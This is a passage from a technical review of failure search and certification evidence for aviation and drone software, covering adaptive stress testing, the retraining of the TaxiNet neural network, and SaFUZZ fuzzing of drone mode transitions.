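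This objection has less force against a search for defects that the existing tests miss, though it would be decisive against an estimate of how often the predictor fails in service. The developers had already tested the published routes, and the sample of 5,000 suggests that the predictor handles them almost perfectly, so a search restricted to realistic routes might well have found nothing. The failures also depend on two waypoints being very close together, and don't seem to depend on the strangest features of the simulated flights, such as the detour over the ocean. A pilot could create such a pair of waypoints on an otherwise normal route by entering one twice by mistake.

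The importance of this failure depends on whether a close pair of waypoints can reach the predictor and how other software handles the resulting arc. Another part of the flight management system might remove duplicates first, the guidance software might reject an arc that is obviously too long, or the autopilot might try to follow it. The team tested the predictor alone, so it could not tell which would happen. The full-system simulation that Moss and colleagues recommend would include the aircraft's dynamics, the guidance and the control feedback. An earlier study had stress tested a trajectory planner inside a full flight management system, but it used sensor noise as the disturbance instead of unusual waypoints.

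The engineers received failing routes as input files that they could replay exactly. Moss and colleagues do not report any repair or retest, and they leave open whether these failures were worth fixing.

### What a search can support under DO-178C

A manufacturer that finds and repairs defects this way might also want credit for the work when it applies for certification. Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021), four of whom had tested the trajectory predictor, took up this question in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*. They asked where AST fits in the software life cycle, which certification objectives it satisfies, and which aspects of it do not fit. They argue for testing the integrated system as well as its components, and conclude that AST is useful for locating errors and "appears to align" with DO-178C. This cautious conclusion comes from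 people who helped to develop the method, so a regulator might not share it.

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) emphasises that DO-178C demands evidence for every objective that a developer claims to have met. To get credit for 5,000 runs, a developer has to name an objective that the runs support.

The easiest way to do this is to turn a failure into a requirement. Suppose the engineers decide that the predictor must merge any two waypoints less than 1,000 feet apart. They write that as a requirement, change the code, and write tests with gaps of 486, 999 and 1,001 feet. DO-178C calls for tests with abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, and these tests would count towards that objective. The search itself earns no credit, but without it nobody would have written the requirement. It therefore makes sense to start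 searching early, when a new requirement is still easy to add, and to search again after each major change.

The engineers could also make the oracle a written requirement that the stated length of every arc agree with its angle and radius to within 10 feet, so that every run of the search would check a requirement. But a developer would still have to explain why 5,000 runs are enough and why these particular runs were chosen. A tree search picks its inputs because earlier ones scored well, whereas an engineer doing ordinary requirements-based testing picks each test for a reason that a reviewer can follow.

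Test runs that trace to no requirement cannot count towards the coverage that DO-178C measures, even if they reach code that no other test has reached. DO-178C also requires developers to test the software on the aircraft's own computer, and runs on a desktop simulator provide little evidence about whether it works there. A search that finds no failures does not by itself satisfy any DO-178C objective.

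The search program may itself contain mistakes. DO-178C distinguishes development tools, such as compilers, which can put errors into the airborne software, from verification tools, which can only fail to detect them. AST is a verification tool. If engineers use it only to find extra failures and check each one themselves, a mistake in the tool will at worst make them miss some failures, and they don't need to qualify it. If they want to use the search to replace a required test, they have to show that the tool is reliable enough, which would be hard for a tool that picks its inputs by trial and error.

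Aviation's security standard, ED-203A in Europe and DO-356A in the United States, leaves more room for this kind of testing because it includes refutation testing, in which testers try to break the software. ForAllSecure's *Leveraging Fuzz Testing to Achieve ED-203A / DO-356A* quotes an objective that calls for a test plan, results that cover the plan, and an analysis that justifies and traces every discrepancy. Fuzz testing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs. ForAllSecure sells a tool for it, so the company has an interest in this reading of the standard. AdaCore's *Guidelines and Considerations* also devotes an annex to fuzz testing, with criteria for coverage and for the testing campaign as a whole.

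A similar record would suit AST. Before the search, the developer would write down which simulator and oracle it will use and how many runs it will do. Afterwards, it would account for every type of failure found, including those it decided not to fix. A reviewer could then check whether the search was serious, which is hard to do from a statement that the team ran some stress tests.

### Overarching Properties

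DO-178C is not the only possible route to approval. In December 2015, the FAA held a workshop to look for simpler ways of approving aircraft equipment, and the group that grew out of it reduced the case for approval to three Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them in an unofficial guide:

- Intent means that the written description of what the product should do is a correct and complete record of what the stakeholders want, including everything that the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
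- Correctness means that the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions, including all known abnormal ones.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

A product that has all three properties should be fit for approval, though Holloway admits that this is an assumption nobody has conclusively demonstrated. Judging whether a product has the properties is also difficult. The group first tried to write evaluation criteria, but case studies in 2018 showed that they were deficient. It then turned to explicit arguments, in which the applicant states why it believes the product has each property.

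Failures found by a search fit more naturally into such an argument than into a list of objectives. If nobody wrote down what the predictor should do with two waypoints 486 feet apart, the failure counts against Intent. If the description covers every valid flight plan, and this plan is valid, the failure counts against Correctness. If the bad arc could endanger the aircraft and comes from leftover code that no requirement calls for, the failure counts against Innocuity. The engineers have to diagnose the failure before they know which of these applies.

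Daw, Beecher and colleagues (2021), in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, illustrate such an argument with software for an uncrewed aircraft that avoids collisions by predicting its own motion with an onboard model. They would certify most of the system under DO-178C and use an Overarching Properties argument only for the model, whose internal values have no specific requirements. The applicant submits a planned argument at the start, the authority replies with rebuttals, and the two exchange responses until they agree. They repeat this process at the end with the finished argument and its evidence.

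In the notation that Daw and colleagues use, a "defeater" is a statement that might stop the audience from believing a conclusion. A reproducible failure is a strong defeater. An applicant that searches for failures before submitting the planned argument can find some of the argument's defeaters and deal with them before the authority finds them. A search that finds none makes the argument somewhat more believable, but how much more depends on how good the search was at finding such failures.

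One constraint on the Overarching Properties is that the product must be correct when it operates as part of the integrated system, or in an environment representative of it. Testing the trajectory predictor on its own cannot establish this, even if every run passes. When Hochwarth and colleagues say that AST also appears to align with the Overarching Properties, they mean a search that can cover the entire system.

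### Evidence for neural networks

Neural networks fit badly with DO-178C's tracing of requirements, so their developers have the most to gain from an alternative. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning system can meet the objectives of DO-178C at Level D, so developers may not need an alternative for software whose failure would do little harm. Certification is harder for software whose failure could cause a crash.

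In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) try to set out what evidence such software would need. They want developers to show, among other things, that a network copes with disturbed inputs, unexpected inputs and inputs it did not see in training. Searching for failures is an obvious way to test this. But they define evidence as material that directly or indirectly confirms that a product meets its requirements, so a failing case can contribute only once the developer has a record of the repair and of the same case passing. They do not address how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk, which a developer planning a search would most want to know.

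The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for an alternative way to approve software of this kind. In July 2026, the FAA published a report on the idea by researchers at GE, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). Some of the researchers had worked on the 2021 study of AST and certification. The report does not represent FAA policy. It describes a hypothetical system in which a neural network uses camera images taken after touchdown to calculate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line. The flight management system and autopilot then steer the aircraft back to the line. The researchers assign this system to Level A, the most demanding level, to test their method properly.

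Innocuity was the hardest property to handle because nobody can identify a part of a neural network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore ask the developer to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to address each one with a requirement on the network or on the software that uses its output. They admit that it is hard to prove such a list complete, and they don't prescribe a particular tool for supporting the argument. A failure search would help, because each failure it finds either matches an entry on the list or shows that an entry is missing.

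One of their requirements is that the flight management system announce a failure if its three position estimates, from cameras on the nose and each wing, disagree for ten cycles in a row. This deals with a single bad camera. But low sun or a faded centre line could mislead all three networks in the same way, and then the estimates would agree and be wrong. A search for such failures would use a miss distance that rewards large position errors only while the three estimates stay close together. If it rewarded any large error, it would spend much of its time on failures that the system already catches.

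Paul and colleagues also insist on keeping two sets of data separate. Developers use one to train, tune and test the network, and a logically separate activity uses the other to verify the finished version for certification. If the developers know the second set, they may produce a network that does well on those images and badly on others. For the same reason, a failing image found by a search becomes development data once engineers have used it to retrain the network. They can keep it as a regression test, but to support a claim that the repaired network is safe, they need images they didn't use in the repair.

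## Finding, diagnosing and retraining away failures in an aircraft taxiing network

If a trajectory predictor mishandles waypoints that are close together, an engineer can add a few lines of code to merge them. A neural network has no such code to edit, so developers mostly fix it by retraining it on different data. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for one network's failures, diagnosed them, retrained the network and tested it again.

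The network is part of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. The network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline and its heading error. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft moves before the camera takes the next image, so an error in one estimate affects the images that follow.

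Boeing built this prototype for a research project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and did not intend to put it into service. It gave the network to testers at Berkeley without describing the training images, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. After a first round of experiments, the testers learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, in case differences between the two sites' computers had affected the results. The published figures come from this second round, when the testers already knew the training details, but both rounds gave qualitatively the same results.

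### Turning the requirement into a distance

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The testers also wanted to start runs up to 8 metres away from it, which would break the requirement at once. For those runs they relaxed it: within 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and it must stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the strict and relaxed forms are

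□(CTE ≤ 1.5)

◇<sub>[0,10]</sub> □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

where CTE (cross-track error) is the distance from the centreline in metres, □ means "from now on", and ◇<sub>[0,10]</sub> means "at some moment in the first 10 seconds".

For each run and formula, VerifAI, the testing toolkit the team used, computes a number called the robustness, ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For the strict form, ρ is 1.5 minus the aircraft's largest distance from the centreline during the run. For the relaxed form, only the last 20 seconds count, because an aircraft that settles within the limit before second 10 must still be within it at second 10.

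If an aircraft starts 6 metres out and its largest deviation after second 10 is 1.1 metres, its robustness is 0.4. If it drifts to 4 metres in second 25, its robustness is −2.5. Robustness therefore works as a miss distance, like the scores that guided the searches of ACAS X and the trajectory predictor, but the toolkit derives it from the requirement, so the engineers don't have to invent it.

### 4,000 random runs

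The team ran TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator and varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. They specified the range of conditions in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. The runs were set between 6 am and 6 pm, a third of them in rain. The aircraft started anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The team chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds, so a better system could have avoided every failure.

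VerifAI can steer a search towards failures, but random sampling was enough to find them here. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs.

Unlike the failure counts from the guided searches of ACAS X and the trajectory predictor, these percentages come from random sampling, so they estimate how often TaxiNet fails in the scenes the team described. They don't estimate how often it would fail in real operations, where few aircraft would start taxiing 8 metres off the line and pointing 30 degrees away from it.

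### From plots to causes

VerifAI stored the settings and robustness of every run in a table, and the team plotted robustness against each setting. Position along the runway produced the worst result. TaxiNet behaved much the same everywhere except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where robustness fell to about −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, where the centreline and edge markings were obscured in the simulated images. TaxiNet also failed consistently in the early morning, which the team put down to dim light.

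The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much better under the clouds. Too much light could not explain the poor performance under a clear sky at 2 pm, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. When the team compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud.

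To test this idea, the team fixed the aircraft's position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. They then repeated the test with X-Plane's shadows switched off, which would be impossible on a real airfield. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is much better evidence than the plots, because a plot against time cannot separate the effect of the shadow from that of changes in the brightness and direction of the light.

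In a second controlled change, the team bypassed the network, gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading, and reran the failures they had found. Every run now met the relaxed requirement, so the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the controller. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) later compared TaxiNet with an ideal version in a similar way, and attributed the extra failures to the vision module, especially near the runway's edges.

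The images with the largest estimation errors are not necessarily the most dangerous. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found starting positions where the network was badly wrong but the aircraft recovered, and others where small errors built up until it left the runway. Engineers who picked images for retraining by error size would spend part of their effort on the wrong ones.

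### Three new training sets

Fremont and colleagues then trained three new versions of the network. Each used the same number of training images and the same training settings as the original, so only the choice of images differed.

| Training images | Runs meeting the relaxed requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, drawn at random from the test scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
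| New, spread evenly over the test scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, weighted towards failures | 86% | 0.5% |

The first new set was a broad sample of positions, times and weather. The second covered the same scenes with evenly spaced points, avoiding the clumps and gaps that random draws leave. General retraining made performance consistent across the day and for each type of cloud, but the network trained on the evenly spaced set still handled the runway crossing badly.

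For the last set, the team took half the images from the 400 metres around the crossing, up from 20%, and 35% from the first 400 metres of the runway, where the network was also weak. The other 1,200 metres supplied 15%, down from 60%. Near the crossing, the aircraft now rarely left the runway, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the other two new ones.

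The team suspected that the training set was too small. With a fixed number of images, each extra picture of the crossing replaces one from elsewhere, and the less-sampled stretches lost three quarters of their images. The overall pass rate rose because the test weighted every stretch of runway equally, and gains at the crossing outweighed losses elsewhere. For an aircraft that seldom passes the crossing, the network trained on evenly spread images could be the better choice.

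Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance, such as 82% versus 83%, or 0.6% versus 0.5%, which is 24 versus 20 aircraft leaving the runway in 4,000 runs. The improvement over the original network is far too large to be chance. But the new training images came from the same scenes and runway as the tests, so part of the improvement may depend on that match and might not carry over to another airport.

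### Training further on the failures

In a follow-up experiment, the team kept the 82% network and trained it further, on its existing images plus 20% more. They tried three kinds of extra images:

| Extra images | Runs meeting the relaxed requirement |
|---|---:|
| More general images | 85% |
| Images from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Images of the runway crossing | 73% |

The "learned failure distribution" came from the cross-entropy method, which shifts its sampling towards failures with each round. After about 1,200 runs, it was drawing roughly 79% of its starting positions from between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, and another 16% from between 1,200 and 1,400 metres. The search had correctly found the weak place, but training on images from this distribution did not improve on the 82% network. Training on the same number of ordinary images raised the score by three points, while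 training on images of the crossing lowered it by nine.

The crossing images came from a 200-metre stretch, a tenth of the runway, and adding them meant that this stretch supplied a quarter of the training data. If the network did no worse on runs starting there, its pass rate on the rest of the runway must have fallen by about ten points or more. Fremont and colleagues don't explain the drop. Images without a visible centreline may have trained the network to rely on other cues, which then caused errors where the centreline was clear. The drop could also be due to chance variation in training, since they report only one network of each kind, though nine points would be a large drop to get by chance.

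A counterexample can show clearly where a network is weak and still be poor training material. When a programmer adds a check for close waypoints, the software handles other routes as before, but retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for every image, so it can break cases that used to pass. Engineers therefore need to retest the whole range of conditions after retraining, including those that caused no failures before. How far they can trust a test they have already used is a separate statistical question.

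After this one round, Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". That rate is for the relaxed requirement, which ignores the first 10 seconds. They suggested further rounds, larger training sets and a more complex network.

### Later work on TaxiNet

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet on its failures, with better results. They first computed the unsafe region, the set of all starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. They then added images from this region to the original training data and continued training the existing network. They had to repeat the failure images to give them enough weight, and keep enough safe images that the network would not lose what it had already learned.

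After retraining, the unsafe region shrank by 20%, and the network's estimation error on a runway at another airport fell by 10%. On that second runway, however, the retrained network was worse than the old one in part of the region. The aircraft also went off course as before where another runway merged from the right, which the added images did not show. Fremont's team had found the same kind of weakness four years earlier.

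Chakraborty and colleagues had more success when they left TaxiNet unchanged and added a second network to monitor the camera images. Whenever this monitor flags an image as likely to lead to a failure, the aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second, and it keeps slowing until the images are no longer flagged or it stops. This cut the unsafe region by 42%, from 25.75% of the possible starting states to 14.83%. However, the monitor also raises false alarms. At one airport that was not in its training data, it caught 99.9% of the dangerous images but classified only 70 to 72% of all images correctly, because it flagged so many safe ones.

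Other researchers have tried to prove properties of taxiing networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (VNN-COMP 2026) includes a benchmark that joins a taxiing controller to a second network, which generates the camera images. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for variations in the image, instead of the thousands of pixels in a camera picture. Competitors' tools must check whether its output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. If the generator's images never include the aircraft's shadow, the proof will not cover the failure that Fremont's team found.

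### Returning failures to training in 2025 and 2026

Engineers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, using a network that finds lane markings in photographs. It scored 80.4 out of 100 on road images and zero on images of airport taxiways, where the line runs down the middle of the picture. After further training on taxiways alone, it scored 94.5 on taxiways and 16.3 on roads. To prevent this, they kept the original network and trained a separate branch for taxiways, with a classifier that sends each image to the right branch. Road performance was unchanged. This works when the new cases are easy to recognise, as taxiways are, but images of the same runway do not divide cleanly into old and new cases as an afternoon shadow moves across it.

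Mixing old data with new is simpler, and the most encouraging evidence for it comes from a real robot arm. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a network that grasped objects about 65% of the time in normal conditions, but only about 10% of the time after the table height changed by a few centimetres. Their tool edited camera images to predict which changes would reduce performance the most. The team then recorded about 100 demonstrations under each of the three worst: blue lighting, a blue table and the changed table height.

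The team trained the network further on batches of 80% old data and 20% new. Success in the three conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also improved in normal conditions and in other lighting and backgrounds for which the team had collected no new data. The team ran only about 20 trials per condition in its main tests, so individual success rates like these are rough, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to noise.

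New data made up about the same proportion of the total as in the TaxiNet follow-up, where it was a sixth, so the proportion alone does not explain the opposite results. The robot's new data covered three different conditions and showed it how to succeed in each, whereas the crossing images covered a single place where the usual markings were missing. Majumdar and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, so that each training step changed the network less. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered without an experiment that varies them separately.

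In simulated driving, an unconstrained search for collisions will produce failures that no system could have avoided, such as a car swerving into the vehicle under test from the next lane. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that training on such cases makes a driving system overcautious, because every action it tries ends in the same penalty. They had a rule-based expert driver attempt the generated scenarios, then made the generator more likely to produce ones the expert could survive. The number of unsolvable scenarios in their comparison fell from 606 to 20, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

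Mei and colleagues then chose training scenarios that the current driving system would probably fail, and updated the selection as the system improved. This reduced collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic compared with the other methods they tested. Fremont's team had also guarded against impossible cases by keeping its starting positions within reach of the centreline. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) also reports good results in normal traffic. A driving agent trained on its scenarios completed 77% of its route on average, against 67% for one trained with an earlier adversarial method. Their collision rates, 16% and 18%, were too close to show a clear difference.

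Restricting a system is sometimes safer than retraining it. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated delivery drone that avoided obstacles in 95% of trials in a 4.5-metre-per-second wind, but in only 55% when the wind speed doubled. They responded partly by limiting flights to winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. They also added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but have not reported how the retrained drone performed.

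In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) took two trained software planners, which plan a car's path, and updated each on seven groups of real driving records, one group after another. The groups were new data sorted by scenario type, not failures that a search had found, so the study is about the risks of updating in general. None of the 24 main series of updates produced a planner that drove measurably better in simulation than the one it started from. Across the 12 series for the weaker planner, 146 scenarios went from pass to fail and 56 went from fail to pass.

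In one series, the other planner's driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318, and most of the drop followed training on a single group of records. Replaying a few hundred stored examples from each earlier group kept the score at 0.828. But on a panel with more than ten times as many scenarios, even this version scored 0.820, slightly below the original planner's 0.851.

Whether retraining appears to help also depends on the test. One test that takes little compute compares the planner's predicted path with the path a human driver took, without simulating the drive. Six of the weaker planner's 12 final versions did better than the original on this test. When Li and colleagues let those six drive in simulation, they all scored lower than the original, though for some the difference was within the margin of error.

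## Failures in rescue drone software that ordinary testing missed

Ordinary code is easier to repair than a neural network, but its faults can be hard to find, and some appear only if a command arrives within a particular second or two. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues searched for such faults in Drone Response, a system that manages several search-and-rescue drones at once (*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, 2026). Their research group has developed the system over eight years with two or three professional software engineers.

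Two layers of software and a human pilot share control of each drone. The application steps through the states of a mission, such as taking off, flying to a waypoint, hovering and landing. It sends instructions to PX4, an open-source autopilot that keeps the drone stable and is always in one of several flight modes. The pilot can take over by changing the mode with a switch on the remote control. According to PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*, the modes that matter here work as follows:

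- In Offboard mode, the drone follows positions or speeds that another program sends, in this case the application.
- In Stabilized mode, the pilot flies by hand. Releasing the sticks levels the drone but does not hold its height or position.
- In Position mode, the pilot also flies by hand, but releasing the sticks brakes the drone and holds it in place.
- In Return mode, the drone climbs to a safe height, flies home and lands.
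- In Land mode, it lands immediately.

According to PX4's *Offboard Mode*, the remote control can only change modes while the drone is in Offboard mode. If the drone is heading for a tree and does not respond to the mode switch, the pilot cannot steer it away.

Problems with modes have caused real accidents. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2020) describes a survey drone that dropped out of automatic flight after a GPS and compass error and needed manual control. By the time the pilot and observer realised it was not responding to the return command, the wind had carried it behind a line of trees, and it hit the roof of a house. In an earlier accident, a pilot tried several times to take control of a hovering drone and failed. The drone then descended and struck a building (AAIB, 2019).

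### Fuzzing with commands instead of characters

SaFUZZ, the tool that Chambers and colleagues built, is a fuzzer, which means it tests software with random or unusual inputs. The technique goes back to a stormy night in the 1980s, when noise on a phone line inserted stray characters into a programmer's commands and crashed several standard programs. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) then fed programs random characters on purpose, and crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the utilities on most of the Unix versions they tested. They counted only crashes and freezes as failures. The tests described in PX4's *Fuzz Tests* similarly look for inputs that crash the code or violate a condition that a programmer has written into the test.

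Software that ignores a pilot's command may neither crash nor freeze, so this kind of fuzzing would miss the failure. SaFUZZ instead varies the commands, their timing and the conditions in which they arrive. An engineer first writes a specification that lists the mission states, flight modes, pilot commands, delays and disturbances to combine. The simulated drone then flies an ordinary mission. When it first reaches the chosen state and mode, SaFUZZ waits for a randomly chosen delay and sends the command. It resets the whole simulation before the next test. Unlike adaptive stress testing, this first round of tests does not use a miss distance to steer towards failures.

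Chambers and colleagues wrote three specifications:

| What the tests varied | Tests | Failing runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| The pilot takes over in different mission states | 3,600 | 10 |
| The pilot orders the drone to hover, land or return, with GPS and compass disturbances | 6,480 | 56 |
| The pilot changes modes around a geofence breach | 1,080 | 11 |

A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers a warning or an automatic response when the drone crosses it. Of the 11,160 tests, 77 failed. The tests took 248 hours on one desktop computer, or about 80 seconds each.

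If a pilot switches to Position mode in mid-flight, the drone should stop and hover, and finishing the mission is a failure. SaFUZZ therefore needed a more carefully designed oracle than earlier drone tests, which had often checked whether the drone finished its mission and stayed close to the planned path. Its oracle is a decision tree, a series of questions about the flight log that sorts each run into pass, fail or invalid. A run is invalid if the intended conditions never arose, or if the delay was so long that the command arrived in the wrong state. The tree took about six hours to write and another hour or two to correct.

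### Why the drone ignored its pilot during take-off

In one failure, the pilot asked for Position mode during take-off and the drone carried on under its own control. The log of a single run isn't enough to identify which of the run's many conditions mattered, so SaFUZZ narrows them down in stages.

SaFUZZ first groups similar failures. It turns each failing run into a list of numbers, with the delay on a common scale and zeros and ones for the state, mode and command. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into groups whose members lie close to the group's average. SaFUZZ picks the run nearest the average in each group as a typical example. It also picks the run farthest from the average, which is the most likely to have a different cause, to give some protection against bad grouping.

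SaFUZZ then runs more tests around each selected failure and collects the results in a truth table, which has a row for each combination of conditions. For the take-off failure, it ran 20 tests in each of three ranges of delay:

| Delay before the request | Runs in which the drone ignored it |
|---|---:|
| Up to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

Whether a request worked depended on the flight mode when it arrived, though an engineer who saw only these figures might suspect an unreliable connection. Take-off starts in Stabilized mode, in which every request failed, and switches partway through to Offboard mode, in which every request worked. In the middle range, 13 of the 20 requests came before the switch and seven came after it. If the delays were spread evenly, the switch happened about 3.6 seconds after the timer started.

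Finally, SaFUZZ draws a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and the conditions that produce it underneath. It keeps the tree small by removing conditions that make no difference. For example, if the drone ignores the request whether the throttle is low or in the middle, SaFUZZ removes the throttle condition. The remaining conditions form a minimal cut set, the smallest combination that is enough to cause the failure. In this case, the drone ignores the request only if it arrives during the Stabilized phase of take-off, which the developers had not known.

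A fault tree can only include conditions that the tool has recorded. Without the flight mode in the log, the tree would have shown short delays as the cause, and an engineer might have told pilots to wait a few seconds before taking over. That would be bad advice in an emergency, and a few seconds might not be enough if take-off became slower.

The first round produced surprisingly few failing runs. If the first specification tried all its combinations equally often, about 60 of its 3,600 tests would have requested Position mode during take-off after a short delay. All of them should have failed, yet the specification produced only ten failing runs of any kind. Chambers and colleagues don't explain the difference. The specification may have paired take-off with Offboard mode, in which the request works, so most tests started the timer after the dangerous phase was over. If so, the first round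 nearly missed the fault, and only the second made the pattern obvious.

### Eleven failures and several kinds of response

SaFUZZ reduced the 77 failing runs to 11 distinct failures. The study's first author and Drone Response's lead software architect reviewed the fault trees and flight logs in two meetings. They judged eight failures to be real and traced the other three to mistakes in the oracle. The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the eight on a physical six-rotor drone running the same software version.

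| Failure in simulation | Judgement | Real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Drone ignores a command to land while hovering | Real | Happened again |
| Drone ignores a request for Position mode during take-off | Real | Happened again |
| Drone flips between Offboard and Land modes after someone reactivates Offboard during landing | Real | Happened again |
| Drone ignores a command to return during take-off | Real, missing requirement | Happened again |
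| Drone ignores a request for Position mode while returning from a geofence breach | Real | Did not happen |
| Drone ignores a request for Position mode after a geofence warning | Real | Did not happen |
| GPS noise makes the drone flip between landing and take-off | Real | Not flown |
| Motors stay armed after a landing in Stabilized mode | Real, but in PX4 | Not flown |
| Three apparent errors after commands to hover or throttle movements | Oracle mistakes | Not flown |

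The ignored landing command was a plain bug that the developers had already found themselves. In July 2024 they fixed it with four code changes that added the missing response. SaFUZZ found the same bug in an older version, but its finding did not lead to the fix.

The drone ignored the return command for a different reason. Nobody had specified what it should do if the pilot ordered it home during take-off. The team decided that it should land. Tests written from the existing requirements would have missed this case, just as they would have missed the altimeter jumps in the landing gear example. In the real flight, after the drone ignored the command, the testers shut down the application's state machine and then could not disarm the drone until they had flown another take-off by hand.

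The three false alarms came from one misunderstanding. PX4 has a separate mode for automatic hovering, and the oracle required the drone to enter it when the pilot commanded a hover. On drones with several rotors, PX4 uses Position mode instead, because the two modes behave alike. Moving the throttle can also trigger Position mode. The researchers corrected the relevant question in the decision tree, which should prevent more false alarms of this kind. Nobody seems to have checked the passing runs in the same way, so the oracle could also contain mistakes that hide failures.

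Chambers and colleagues suggest remedies for the remaining failures but do not report repairing or retesting them. The group did fix a problem and test the fix in earlier work with another fuzzer. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a pilot takes over with the throttle in the wrong position. PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before the motors would start, but a pilot who took over with it still down could crash the drone. Pilots therefore had to move the throttle to the middle during take-off, and under pressure they often left it slightly off-centre. Because a reminder would have added to their workload, the team changed the take-off routine so that the throttle could start in the middle, and confirmed in a real flight that this worked.

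The real flights also support some of the eight "real" failures more strongly than others. In the test of switching between Offboard and Land modes, the drone nearly crashed and the pilot had to rescue it, so there is little doubt about that fault. But both failures that did not recur involved a geofence, and the researchers think the simulator models geofences poorly. If they are right, the architect accepted two failures that real drones don't have. One uneventful flight is weak evidence, though, because a failure may depend on timing. Real flights can also reveal faults that simulation misses. The HIFuzz team had struggled for months with a take-off bug that appeared in about one of every seven real take-offs and never in the simulator.

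### Eighteen months of ordinary development

Chambers and colleagues froze a copy of Drone Response in January 2024 to see whether the developers would have found these failures without SaFUZZ. The developers kept working on the main version for 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The researchers did not run SaFUZZ on the frozen copy until July 2025, so its results could not have helped the developers.

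By then, the developers had made 889 changes to the main version. The researchers used a script to pick out the 147 that mentioned a PX4 mode or one of the application's 28 states, read them, and found four that fixed errors in modes or states. They also went through the bug reports, then gave all this material to the lead architect and asked which of SaFUZZ's eight failures the developers had found independently. The architect identified one, the ignored landing command. The developers had fixed only one other error of this kind, and it was in a feature that did not exist in January 2024, so as far as anyone could tell, SaFUZZ had not missed anything that the developers had caught.

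It is a little unfair to the developers to say they found only one of the eight failures. The motor fault is in PX4, so they would not normally fix it in their own code, and the two geofence failures may not exist on real drones. They found one of the other five. The result is still impressive, because three of the four they missed happened again in real flight. Drone Response is meant for search and rescue, where a pilot may need to take over quickly.

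It is less certain that these faults remained after 18 months. The script would have missed a fix that did not mention a mode or state by name, and the developers could have removed a fault by accident while rewriting something else. Running SaFUZZ's failing tests on the July 2025 version would have shown whether the faults remained, but Chambers and colleagues do not report doing so.

The evaluation also depends heavily on one group of people. The same researchers built the drones' software and the fuzzer, and the same architect decided which failures were real and which ones the developers had found. Reviewers can disagree about such decisions, as four did initially on 12 of the 29 test flights they judged for the HIFuzz study. In one of the 12, the pilot pressed the switch to kill the motors and the drone flew home instead, which is safe but not what the pilot asked for. The evaluation's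 best evidence is the four failures that recurred in real flight, which depend much less on anyone's judgement.

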